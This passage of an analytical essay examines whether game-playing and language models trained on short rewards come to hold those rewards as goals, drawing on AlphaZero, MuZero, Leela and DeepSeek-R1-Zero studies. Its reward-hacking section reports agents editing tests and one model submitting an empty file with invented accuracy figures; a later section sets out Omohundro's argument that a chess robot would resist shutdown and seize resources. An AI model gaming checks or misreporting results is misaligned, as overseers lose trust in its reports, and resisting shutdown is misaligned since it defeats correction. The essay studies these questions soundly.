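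To test how much its hand-made reward mattered, OpenAI trained a program in 2018 to play the one-against-one version of Dota 2 with a reward only for winning or losing. The program learned about ten times more slowly than with the hand-made reward, and its progress stalled for a while partway through. It reached a rating of 70 on the TrueSkill scale, about the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best one-against-one program reached 90. OpenAI presented this as a pleasant surprise, and it is good evidence that a win-only reward can work in a fairly long game. However, the full game has ten heroes and lasts much longer, so the win-only reward would presumably have been at a greater disadvantage there.

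DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, had a reward much closer to AlphaZero's, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The difficulty was finding good strategies through exploration. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10<sup>26</sup>. Many good strategies depend on a long series of preparations that look pointless until the last is in place, so a program that varies its play at random is unlikely to find them.

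AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During later training, it received extra rewards for following human players' opening plans and a penalty for straying too far from human play. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to this result. They also had to modify self-play, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that learns to beat its latest version may no longer be able to beat an older one. They trained AlphaStar against a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses.

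### Playing with people who have their own conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another player's units, so players have to cooperate with some of their rivals, and perfect play doesn't have a single value as it does in two-player zero-sum games.

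Driving is a simpler example of the same problem. It doesn't matter which side of the road people use, as long as they all use the same one. Two copies of a program that learned by self-play would settle on one side and never crash into each other. But if they settled on the left, the program would drive into oncoming traffic in France, where people drive on the right.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta trained a program called DORA through self-play, without human games. "No-press" means the players can't exchange messages. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The method and the style of objective were the same in both versions, so the comparison is unusually clean. Bakhtin and colleagues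 concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the seven-player game.

Later programs succeeded by staying close to human play. Meta's Diplodocus learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, its two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, which also negotiated in ordinary language, ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in a 2022 online league.

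Silver and colleagues could reply with their advice to treat other players as part of the environment. The problem then has a single best value again, which is the highest reward obtainable among those particular players. Among French drivers, for example, the answer is to keep right. This is correct, but the learner then needs experience with those players, and nobody can play 44 million games of Diplomacy with people. The approach therefore solves the problem of conventions but gives up the advantage of learning from simulated games.

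### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The strongest recent case for short rewards comes from language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with a reward that a few lines of code could compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two parts. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer, or code that passed a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

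The model answered each question 16 times. Each answer then received a score A that compared its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all 16 answers use the right format and four are correct, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce the rest. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

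On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and its most common answer was counted. The average human competitor scored far lower. The model's reasoning also grew much longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how at this stage.

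These gains did not extend to everything. DeepSeek later trained the full DeepSeek-R1 with human-style examples and with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The two models are close in mathematics, but the full model does much better at following instructions, at giving general answers and on one of the programming tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
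| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, since its reward didn't depend on using one language. When the developers added a reward for consistent language, accuracy fell slightly.

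### What the pretrained model contributed

AlphaZero began with random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from web pages and books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, and some answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

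This was necessary because, under the formula for A, if all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. At the initial AIME accuracy of 15.6%, a group of 16 answers would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer if all the questions were equally hard. If the model had got one answer in a million right, the chance would have been 0.0016%. Pretraining therefore made the first rewards easy for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reach, roughly as human games did for AlphaStar.

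Researchers disagree about how much the later training adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that training had mostly made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already find.

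*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a reward for correct answers raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, while a completely random reward raised it by 21.4. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. An improvement after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward taught the model anything about mathematics, because the training may have brought out habits the model already had.

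Other evidence, however, suggests that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and found that it could solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used artificial problems to control exactly what a model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but not when they were far too hard or already easy.

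The tests with many attempts are weaker evidence against the short-reward view than they may seem, because even a random Go player would produce a perfect game given enough attempts. A player's skill depends on how few attempts it needs, so turning a solution that appears once in 300 attempts into one that appears most of the time is a large gain in skill. But the results do weaken the comparison with AlphaZero, because DeepSeek's short reward improved a model that already contained an enormous amount of information from human writing.

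### When passing the check is easier than doing the task

In Go, meeting the win condition is the same as winning, but in most other tasks a short check only approximates what people want. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to score answers on their reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit neural networks that do the scoring. They consider this kind of training an open problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check.

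Software tests give a simple pass-or-fail reward, but an agent that can edit files may be able to earn it by changing the tests, writing code that handles only the tested cases, or finding the answers on the computer. Researchers call this reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions. A program playing chess can also cheat if it has access to the computer that runs the game, and some language models have done so.

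*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents realistic tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One task was to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, noticed that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to save time.

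DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts many times more often than DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining but then learned mainly from examples. This fits the view that simple rewards encourage cheating, but all of the models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced cheating less readily than expected. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for loopholes.

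The security company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that cheating rates among current models range from below 1% for the best to above 60% for the worst. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get a reward for passing a check. The best models' low rates mean that cheating is avoidable, at least on the tasks tested.

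Better checks also reduce cheating. When Thaman protected the scoring files and limited what the agents could read, most of the cheating disappeared and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But the agents cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where the honest solution took more work and the same shortcuts were as easy as before. This is a reason to doubt that a short reward will scale to very difficult work, because the reward favours whichever way of passing the check the learner finds first.

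### Successes that people hear about

Discussions of short objectives usually start from famous programs, and a program generally becomes famous by succeeding, as AlphaGo did when its victory made news around the world. Plaat recalls that, before 2013, many master's students had tried neural networks in game-playing programs and found them too slow and inaccurate; few people have heard of their theses.

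This selection effect can be large. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts with a short reward, 100 succeed and 900 fail, and that every success becomes well known but only one failure in 50 does. People would then hear of 100 successes and 18 failures, and would put the success rate at about 85% when it was really 10%. These numbers are invented, and the true rate is unknown because nobody has counted all the attempts.

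The effect does not weaken step 5, which needs only one sound example. It matters a great deal for the broader reading of step 4, which is a claim about how often this happens. Whether a new task meets the four conditions is a better guide to whether self-play will learn it than the number of famous successes, but it is not a guarantee, since self-play failed to learn Nim, which meets all four.

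## Where the aim of winning is held in a game-playing program

Step 6 of the argument is that training on an objective gives a system that objective as its own goal. This is partly an engineering question about where the win condition is in the program and how it got there. In AlphaZero, it could be in the rules code that scores finished games inside the search, in the value network that predicts the result, or in the policy network that suggests moves. Programmers wrote the rules code, and training shaped both networks, which started as random numbers.

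### The rules code inside the search

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind wrote AlphaZero's win condition once, and the program uses it in two ways. During training, the rules code scores each finished game and the network learns from the scores. During search, including in matches played after training has ended, the same code scores any simulation that reaches the end of a game. If a simulated line ends in checkmate, the program adds +1 or −1 to its totals without using the value network.

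So AlphaZero didn't have to learn this part of the aim in training. Even with random weights, it would usually give checkmate if it could do so in one move. With about 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, its search would almost certainly try the mating move, and the rules code would return +1 each time it did.

Suppose somebody changed the rules code in the fully trained program's search so that giving checkmate counted as a loss, but left the networks alone. The program would open the game much as before, because hardly any simulations would reach the end and the value network would still give high scores to positions that usually lead to a win under the normal rules. Once the search could reach a checkmate, the program would avoid giving it, so it would probably build up winning positions and never finish them.

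| Part of AlphaZero | Source of the win condition | Where it has most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules code in the search | Programmers wrote it | Positions close to the end of the game |
| Value network | Learned from the results of self-play | Positions far from the end |
| Policy network | Learned by copying the search | The choice of which moves the search examines |

### A dispute about what the search aims at

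In an online comment thread, an AI researcher argued that reward shapes a system during training but is not what the trained system tries to get. An independent essayist countered that AlphaZero was an obvious exception because it plans.

The researcher replied that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on a learned evaluator. Training an evaluator on a reward and then searching with it does not make the whole system optimise that reward. The system might instead pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". Winning is on this list because the reward is a number in a computer, not the win itself, although the two always coincide in chess.

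The essayist answered that the search corrects the evaluator. If it runs for long enough, it expands the complete game tree, and the true results at the endings override any errors in the network's estimates. On this view the network is only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves time without changing what the search calculates. If the network overvalues captures, the search will find the positions where capturing loses and will stop recommending it there.

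The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. The researcher accepted that a system would be optimising the reward if most of its optimisation came from explicit search over true rewards. The two disagreed only about whether AlphaZero is such a system.

The essayist is right about the limit. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) notes that in zero-sum games this kind of search converges on the value of perfect play as the number of simulations grows. But no computer could get anywhere near that limit in chess or Go, so the theorem doesn't establish what the search does after 800 simulations, or after 10 million.

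The policy network is more like a cache than the value network is, because it learns to reproduce the visit counts of earlier searches and so stores the results of past computation. The value network learns from the results of games, which no search had worked out in advance. An ordinary cache also returns exactly what the full calculation would have returned, whereas KataGo's value network estimated a 99% chance of winning games that KataGo was about to lose.

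### Winning a piece and getting mated

A small example shows how the two sources of value mix. Suppose a move in chess wins a piece. The search visits the move nine times without reaching the end of a game, and the value network's predictions average +0.6. Then the search discovers that the capture lets the opponent force checkmate, and the next 31 visits all end there. Each of them adds −1 from the rules code, so the move's average becomes

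(9 × 0.6 + 31 × (−1)) / 40 = −25.6 / 40 = −0.64

The nine optimistic predictions stay in the average, but the true results outweigh them. If 391 visits ended in mate instead of 31, the average would be about −0.96. A real search would usually switch to another move much sooner, because the average falls to 0.03 after only five visits that end in mate.

This matches the essayist's description of AlphaZero. If the mate were 30 moves further away, no simulation would reach it, and all 40 visits would return predictions from the value network. Unless the network had learned to recognise the danger, the average would stay near +0.6 and the program would take the piece. The researcher's description fits this case better, since the value network alone determines the move. Most opening and middlegame positions are like this, because the end of the game is dozens of moves away and each simulation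 adds only about one new position to the tree.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela Chess Zero's policy network gets wrong, although one of its earlier layers had favoured the right move. Each puzzle has a single clearly winning line. They then ran the whole program, including its search, and recorded how often it played the right first move.

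| Search budget (positions) | Right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The zero in the first row comes from how the puzzles were chosen, because with a budget of one position the program plays the policy network's top-ranked move.

A search of ordinary size corrected nearly every mistake, but it did not need true results to do so, and these figures therefore support the essayist less than they first appear to. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's value network already rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy network's choice. A few visits were therefore enough for the value network's rating to override the policy network's choice, and both networks are learned. Fewer than half of the puzzles end in checkmate, so in many of the rest the search probably never reached the end of a game.

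Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses to produce training data, which has different settings, and it preferred a wrong move in only 49 of the puzzles. In most of these, the value network rated the winning position as lost, so the search rarely visited it. The ring attack on KataGo is a more extreme case, in which the value network was badly wrong and even 10 million simulations per move usually failed to save the game. Search of a practical size corrects the policy network well, but it corrects the value network reliably only near the end of the game.

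The researcher's account therefore fits most of a normal game better. But this doesn't show that the learned evaluator is aimed at capturing pieces or at some other substitute for winning. Testing that requires positions where the best move for winning differs from the best move for the substitute.

### Giving away points

Go has many such positions because it has a score. Suppose a player can choose a safe line that wins by half a point, or a gamble that wins by 20.5 points half the time and loses by 10.5 points otherwise. The gamble's average margin is 5 points, so a program that maximises its score should take it. A program that receives only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss should play safe, because the safe line is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0 on average.

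AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in 2016 seemed to show this preference. Professionals thought some positions were even, or better for Lee, in games that AlphaGo went on to win. Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that they were looking for a lead in territory, which human players build when trying to win. AlphaGo's objective was to maximise its chance of winning by any margin. The objective did not include territory, and maximising that chance turned out not to require a visible lead.

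AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added that the loss had at least partly invalidated the analysis. Games that looked close might have reflected a quirk of Monte Carlo tree search rather than play too good for humans to follow. As the essayist noted in the comment thread, tree-search programs were known for giving up territory or pieces to secure a win when ahead, and for taking big risks when behind. A search that counts only wins would tend to do this with almost any evaluator, so AlphaGo's style is weak evidence about what its networks had learned.

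Changing the training target gives a more direct test. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9 × 9 board to predict the final score instead of the winner. They divided the score by 81, the number of intersections on the board, so each extra point changed the target by 1/81 whether or not it changed the winner. After 1.4 million games of self-play, the program had stopped improving.

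The researchers compared the score-trained program with SAI, a program of the AlphaGo Zero type that they had trained on wins and losses. The score-trained program won 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated 3000 but only 15.5% against one rated 3500. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, often from good positions. In balanced games, it gambled on increasing its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

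The experiment was limited to a single training run on a small board, and the score may simply be harder to learn from. The researchers also kept a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous best, so even this program was partly selected for winning. Still, one would expect this change in style if the learned evaluator reflects the number it was trained on.

Rewarding a program for points can also make it win more often. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a tree-search program in the tile-laying game Carcassonne. The version that used the score difference as its reward beat the version that used only wins, draws and losses in 45 of 50 games when it moved first and in 48 of 50 when it moved second. A likely reason is that the searches were small, at 400 simulations. If nearly every line the search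 tries ends in a win, the result gives it almost no basis for choosing between moves, but the margin still does. The programmers' actual goal can therefore be a poor guide for a weak search.

Indifference to the margin of victory can hurt even a strong program. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) observe in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that AlphaZero-type programs make slack moves when victory seems certain, and occasionally lose their advantage as a result. They studied this in a game with two chess kings on a 3 × 9 board. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side, and a game that goes on too long is a draw.

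Programs trained only on rewards of +1, 0 and −1 took some time to unlearn moves that let games against a perfect player run out of time. Even at the end of training, they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions, and they were not rewarded for doing so. A program whose reward also depended on speed reached perfect play quickly. Leela's developers also wanted shorter wins, and they put part of that preference into the search code. According to Sandmann and colleagues, this part can shift a move's value by at most 0.0345 under the default settings.

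Material in chess is the equivalent of territory in Go, and counting it is misleading in a position called a fortress. The defender has less material but has arranged it so that the attacker can't make progress, and the game should be drawn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on one of Leela's networks, describes a fortress in which the network found the only move that holds the draw and rated the position as drawn. Leela's developers picked out this single example, but it fits the evidence from Go. In ordinary positions, the learned parts of these programs seem to track the result rather than the signs of success that human players rely on. The games don't show whether those parts track winning itself or something that accompanied winning throughout training.

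### MuZero learns the endings too

DeepMind's MuZero removes the handwritten win condition from the search. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a predicted result, as AlphaZero's network does. Training requires only that, over five moves at a time, the move probabilities match those from the search and the predicted results match those of real games, so the hidden states don't have to describe the board.

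Real games still end under the real rules, with a reward of +1, 0 or −1, so the objective is the same as AlphaZero's. But MuZero's search is given none of the rules except the list of legal moves in the current position, so it gets no signal when a simulated game ends. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search can continue past a checkmate into positions that don't exist, and that they train the network to keep predicting the same result there.

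In the example with the captured piece, MuZero's 31 visits to the mating line would return predictions instead of true results. If the network had learned to recognise the mate and predicted −0.95, the average would be −0.60, close to AlphaZero's −0.64. If it had missed the mate and still predicted +0.6, the average would stay at +0.6 however long the search continued. The essayist's argument about the limit fails for MuZero because more search converges on the game as the network models it, including any mistakes.

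MuZero nevertheless played as well as AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly better in Go, using 16 blocks of layers for each evaluation where AlphaZero used 20. It also played better with longer searches. Each Go search in training took about a tenth of a second, but MuZero still matched AlphaZero when both had up to ten seconds per move. The learned model was therefore about as useful in practice as the real rules, even in searches much longer than those in training.

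The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how finished games are scored, because MuZero also learned what each move does and used a different network. But it shows that a program can reach superhuman play without a win condition coded into its search. A program with part of its aim written by hand can be about as strong as one that learned all of its aim, so we can't tell from strength alone where the aim is held.

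Search helped much less on the 57 Atari games that MuZero also learned. The improvement levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this to mean that the policy network had learned much of what search would add.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well chess networks play without tree search. A program using only a policy network plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. With only a value network, it tries each legal move and chooses the one that leaves the opponent with the worst predicted result. They also trained their own transformer with 270 million weights.

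| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| New transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |

AlphaZero's lead of 478 points over its own value network corresponds to an expected score of about 94%, so search adds a great deal of playing strength. The figures don't separate the effect of reaching true endings from that of averaging many predictions. In both programs, the value network alone is stronger than the policy network alone. This fits their training, which connects the value network directly to the results of games.

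The new transformer is further from the win condition than either. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Although it never learned from the result of a game, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299.

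Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the training data recorded a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate was three moves away or fifteen. The transformer could then rate several moves as equally good. Because it has no memory of its earlier moves, it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another, and could draw or even lose a game that it should have won easily.

This is the slackness of a win-only program, and it can't be a quirk of tree search because the transformer played without search. Its training target barely distinguished between winning moves, so the transformer didn't learn to either. Ruoss and colleagues put some of the aim back into the program by hand. They had Stockfish choose among the transformer's top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The transformer also couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes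 the game a draw, so they wrote code that set the value of such moves to 50%.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A program without a tree search may still look ahead, because its network could do something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not.

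In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead would need information about h4, but one that judged the knight move only by its general appearance would have no special use for it.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) sharply lowered the odds of the correct first move. The average effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most important unrelated square had a much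 smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a pathway that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. The pathway depends on one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, and setting that number to zero made a large difference in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

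These results come from difficult puzzles with one best line, so the network may look ahead much less in quiet positions. The experiments also didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a real search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. The network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and about alternative lines, though this varied a lot between positions.

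Looking ahead to a checkmate helps only if something in the network then favours the move that leads to it. Sandmann and colleagues collected puzzles in which this last step fails. The network looks ahead much as it does in the puzzles it solves, and the probe still predicts the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, but the final output ranks another move higher. About 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chooses a quiet move instead. Nearly a quarter of the puzzles are checkmates in two.

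The search that generates Leela's training data would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The objective therefore doesn't cause the mistake, and such positions are probably too rare in self-play. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the network has learned a general preference for safe moves, which usually helps it win, and that its last layers apply this preference even where a safe move gives up a win.

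They tested the explanation by altering the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the alteration. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved, so in some positions the preference for safety had been helping it find the win.

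## Whether a program that plays to win wants to win

Leela's network looks ahead and tends to choose safe moves, and both tendencies help it win. Step 6 of the argument is that any system trained on a win condition, including Leela, wants to win, but people who argue about this often mean different things by a goal.

### Three senses of having a goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. MIRI's *The Problem* calls an AI's behaviour goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. An AI can do this without humanlike desires or emotions. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy and switches to another plan if the opponent blocks one.

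By this definition, a chess engine has the goal of winning, at least during a game. Some engines fit the definition less well. For example, the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search sometimes switched between winning plans until it could no longer win. The definition also covers the sheet of paper with a perfect policy for tic-tac-toe, as long as somebody makes the moves written on it.

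The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from its code, but that would take far too long. Asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do is much quicker. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, a system passes the test if treating it as though it had beliefs and desires lets people predict what it will do, whether or not it "really" has them. Good chess computers pass because people can predict their moves by assuming they want to win.

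The test becomes less clear when a program makes a big mistake. Someone who assumes only that KataGo wants to win would expect it to rescue a ring of stones that the opponent is about to capture, but KataGo doesn't. The observer can still predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and falsely believes the ring is safe. But an observer who is free to add any belief can make almost any desire fit the moves.

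In the most demanding sense, a goal is an aim that would guide a system's actions in new situations. A person who wants to win a chess match may study the opponent's old games, complain about the lighting or, if unscrupulous, secretly consult a computer. Step 6 matters mainly for this sense of a goal. A program can satisfy both MIRI's definition and Dennett's test during its games without having an aim of this kind.

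Testing whether a chess engine wants to win is hard because the engine can only output moves. AlphaZero's policy network has no output for other actions, such as complaining about the lighting. A programmer could add one, but its weights would start out random, so its first uses would not reflect anything AlphaZero had learned.

The search is a partial exception. Suppose a programmer added a move to the rules code that removed the enemy king and won at once, and gave this move some probability in the policy network. The search would soon try the move, the coded win condition would return +1, and AlphaZero would start playing it. Its aim partly carries over to a new action here, but only because the simulator includes the action and its result. A chess simulator doesn't include a power switch, so searching through it can't reveal that the switch needs protecting.

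### "Chess bots do not have goals"

The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to MIRI's use of Stockfish. It lists several things that one might expect of a player who was trying to win but that a chess bot never does:

- When the opponent makes an illegal move, the bot neither claims the game nor cheats in return.
- It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or lure weak ones into mistakes.
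- It doesn't look for more games to win.

The post argues that a deeper network or longer training would not change this, because training never rewards such behaviour.

Some of the post's details don't fit AlphaZero. The post says that a bot gets no reward for winning after training, and that it has no information that successive boards belong to the same game. AlphaZero does stop learning after training, but its search still scores the wins it finds, and its input includes the eight most recent positions. The post's main argument doesn't depend on either point.

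That argument concerns utility functions, which assign every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Many utility functions rank the same legal chess moves as best but differ on everything else. Only a few of them would mean trying to win in the wider world, and training on legal moves can't distinguish those from the rest. The post adds that any neurons dealing with the wider world would be wasted, since they wouldn't help choose a move.

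Four possible aims for AlphaZero illustrate the problem:

| Possible aim | In a legal game | If it could change the recorded result | If someone were about to switch it off between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the current game by legal moves | Plays the best move | Leaves the record alone | Does nothing |
| Have the record show a win in the current game | Plays the best move | Changes the record | Does nothing |
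| Win as many games as possible by legal moves | Plays the best move | Leaves the record alone | Tries to prevent it |
| Play the move with the best predicted result | Plays the best move | Leaves the record alone | Does nothing |

All four fit AlphaZero's chess training games equally well, because it had no chance in those games to do anything in the last two columns.

One person replied to the post that MIRI was claiming a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within the rules of chess, not that Stockfish would become a superintelligence. The poster answered that every training environment is simpler than the real world, so all AI learns in a narrow domain to some extent, and the same doubt applies to language models.

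A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* also replied that they had never heard anyone say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The employee explained that the chess example answers two common objections, that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue one aim over a long period. On this view, chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. Someone could list every output in advance and check that none would kill anybody, which is impossible for a fully general system.

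The poster then argued that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model can write anything, but the poster expected that training one to play chess would not make it want to win, because the training would reward only good moves. Another participant pointed out that AlphaGo's network represents only the board and the possible moves, whereas a language model learns a great deal about people from its training text.

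The employee's safety argument works for any engine whose output goes only to a chessboard, whatever the engine's goal is and even if it has none. The safety of chess engines is therefore not evidence for or against step 6.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "goal". The MIRI employee counts steady pursuit of a win within the game as a goal. The poster calls a system goal-oriented only if a simple description of its preferences predicts its actions in general. The poster holds that "trying to win" fails this standard because a chess bot ignores many real-world actions that would help it win. This is weak evidence, since the bot can't take those actions. The poster's better argument is that nothing in the training would have produced an aim of winning that extends beyond the game.

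### Omohundro's chess robot

Long before AlphaZero, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. Otherwise, he argued, it would stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk based on the paper, explains the reasoning. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so if it values playing chess and can foresee what the switch does, it will rate being off as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing time, energy and matter, because these would help it with almost any goal. It will protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would not work towards the present one. MIRI makes much the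 same argument about superintelligence, saying that any attempt to shut it down or change its goal would be an obstacle to it.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. He therefore assumes that his chess robot has an aim that carries over to new situations, along with the knowledge and means to act on it. AlphaZero doesn't fit this definition because it has no model of anything beyond the board. Omohundro's argument shows what could follow if a powerful chess player had such an aim, but not that training on chess would produce one, so someone could accept the whole argument and still agree with *Chess bots do not have goals*.

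The danger also depends on what the aim is. Omohundro imagines that the robot has an internal counter of the games it has won. If its utility function is the size of the counter, it can raise the counter without playing, which it would have no reason to do if the function referred to games actually won. The robot would resist being switched off only if its aim extended over many games. AlphaZero's reward concerned one game at a time, and it never got more for playing another. So even if step 6 were right and AlphaZero had taken on its objective as its own goal, that goal would give it no reason to stay switched on after the game was over.

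### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

The disagreement over chess bots is an instance of a general problem, which is that many different goals could lie behind the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem precisely. They describe a decision-maker as a combination of two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, well or badly:

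π = p(R)

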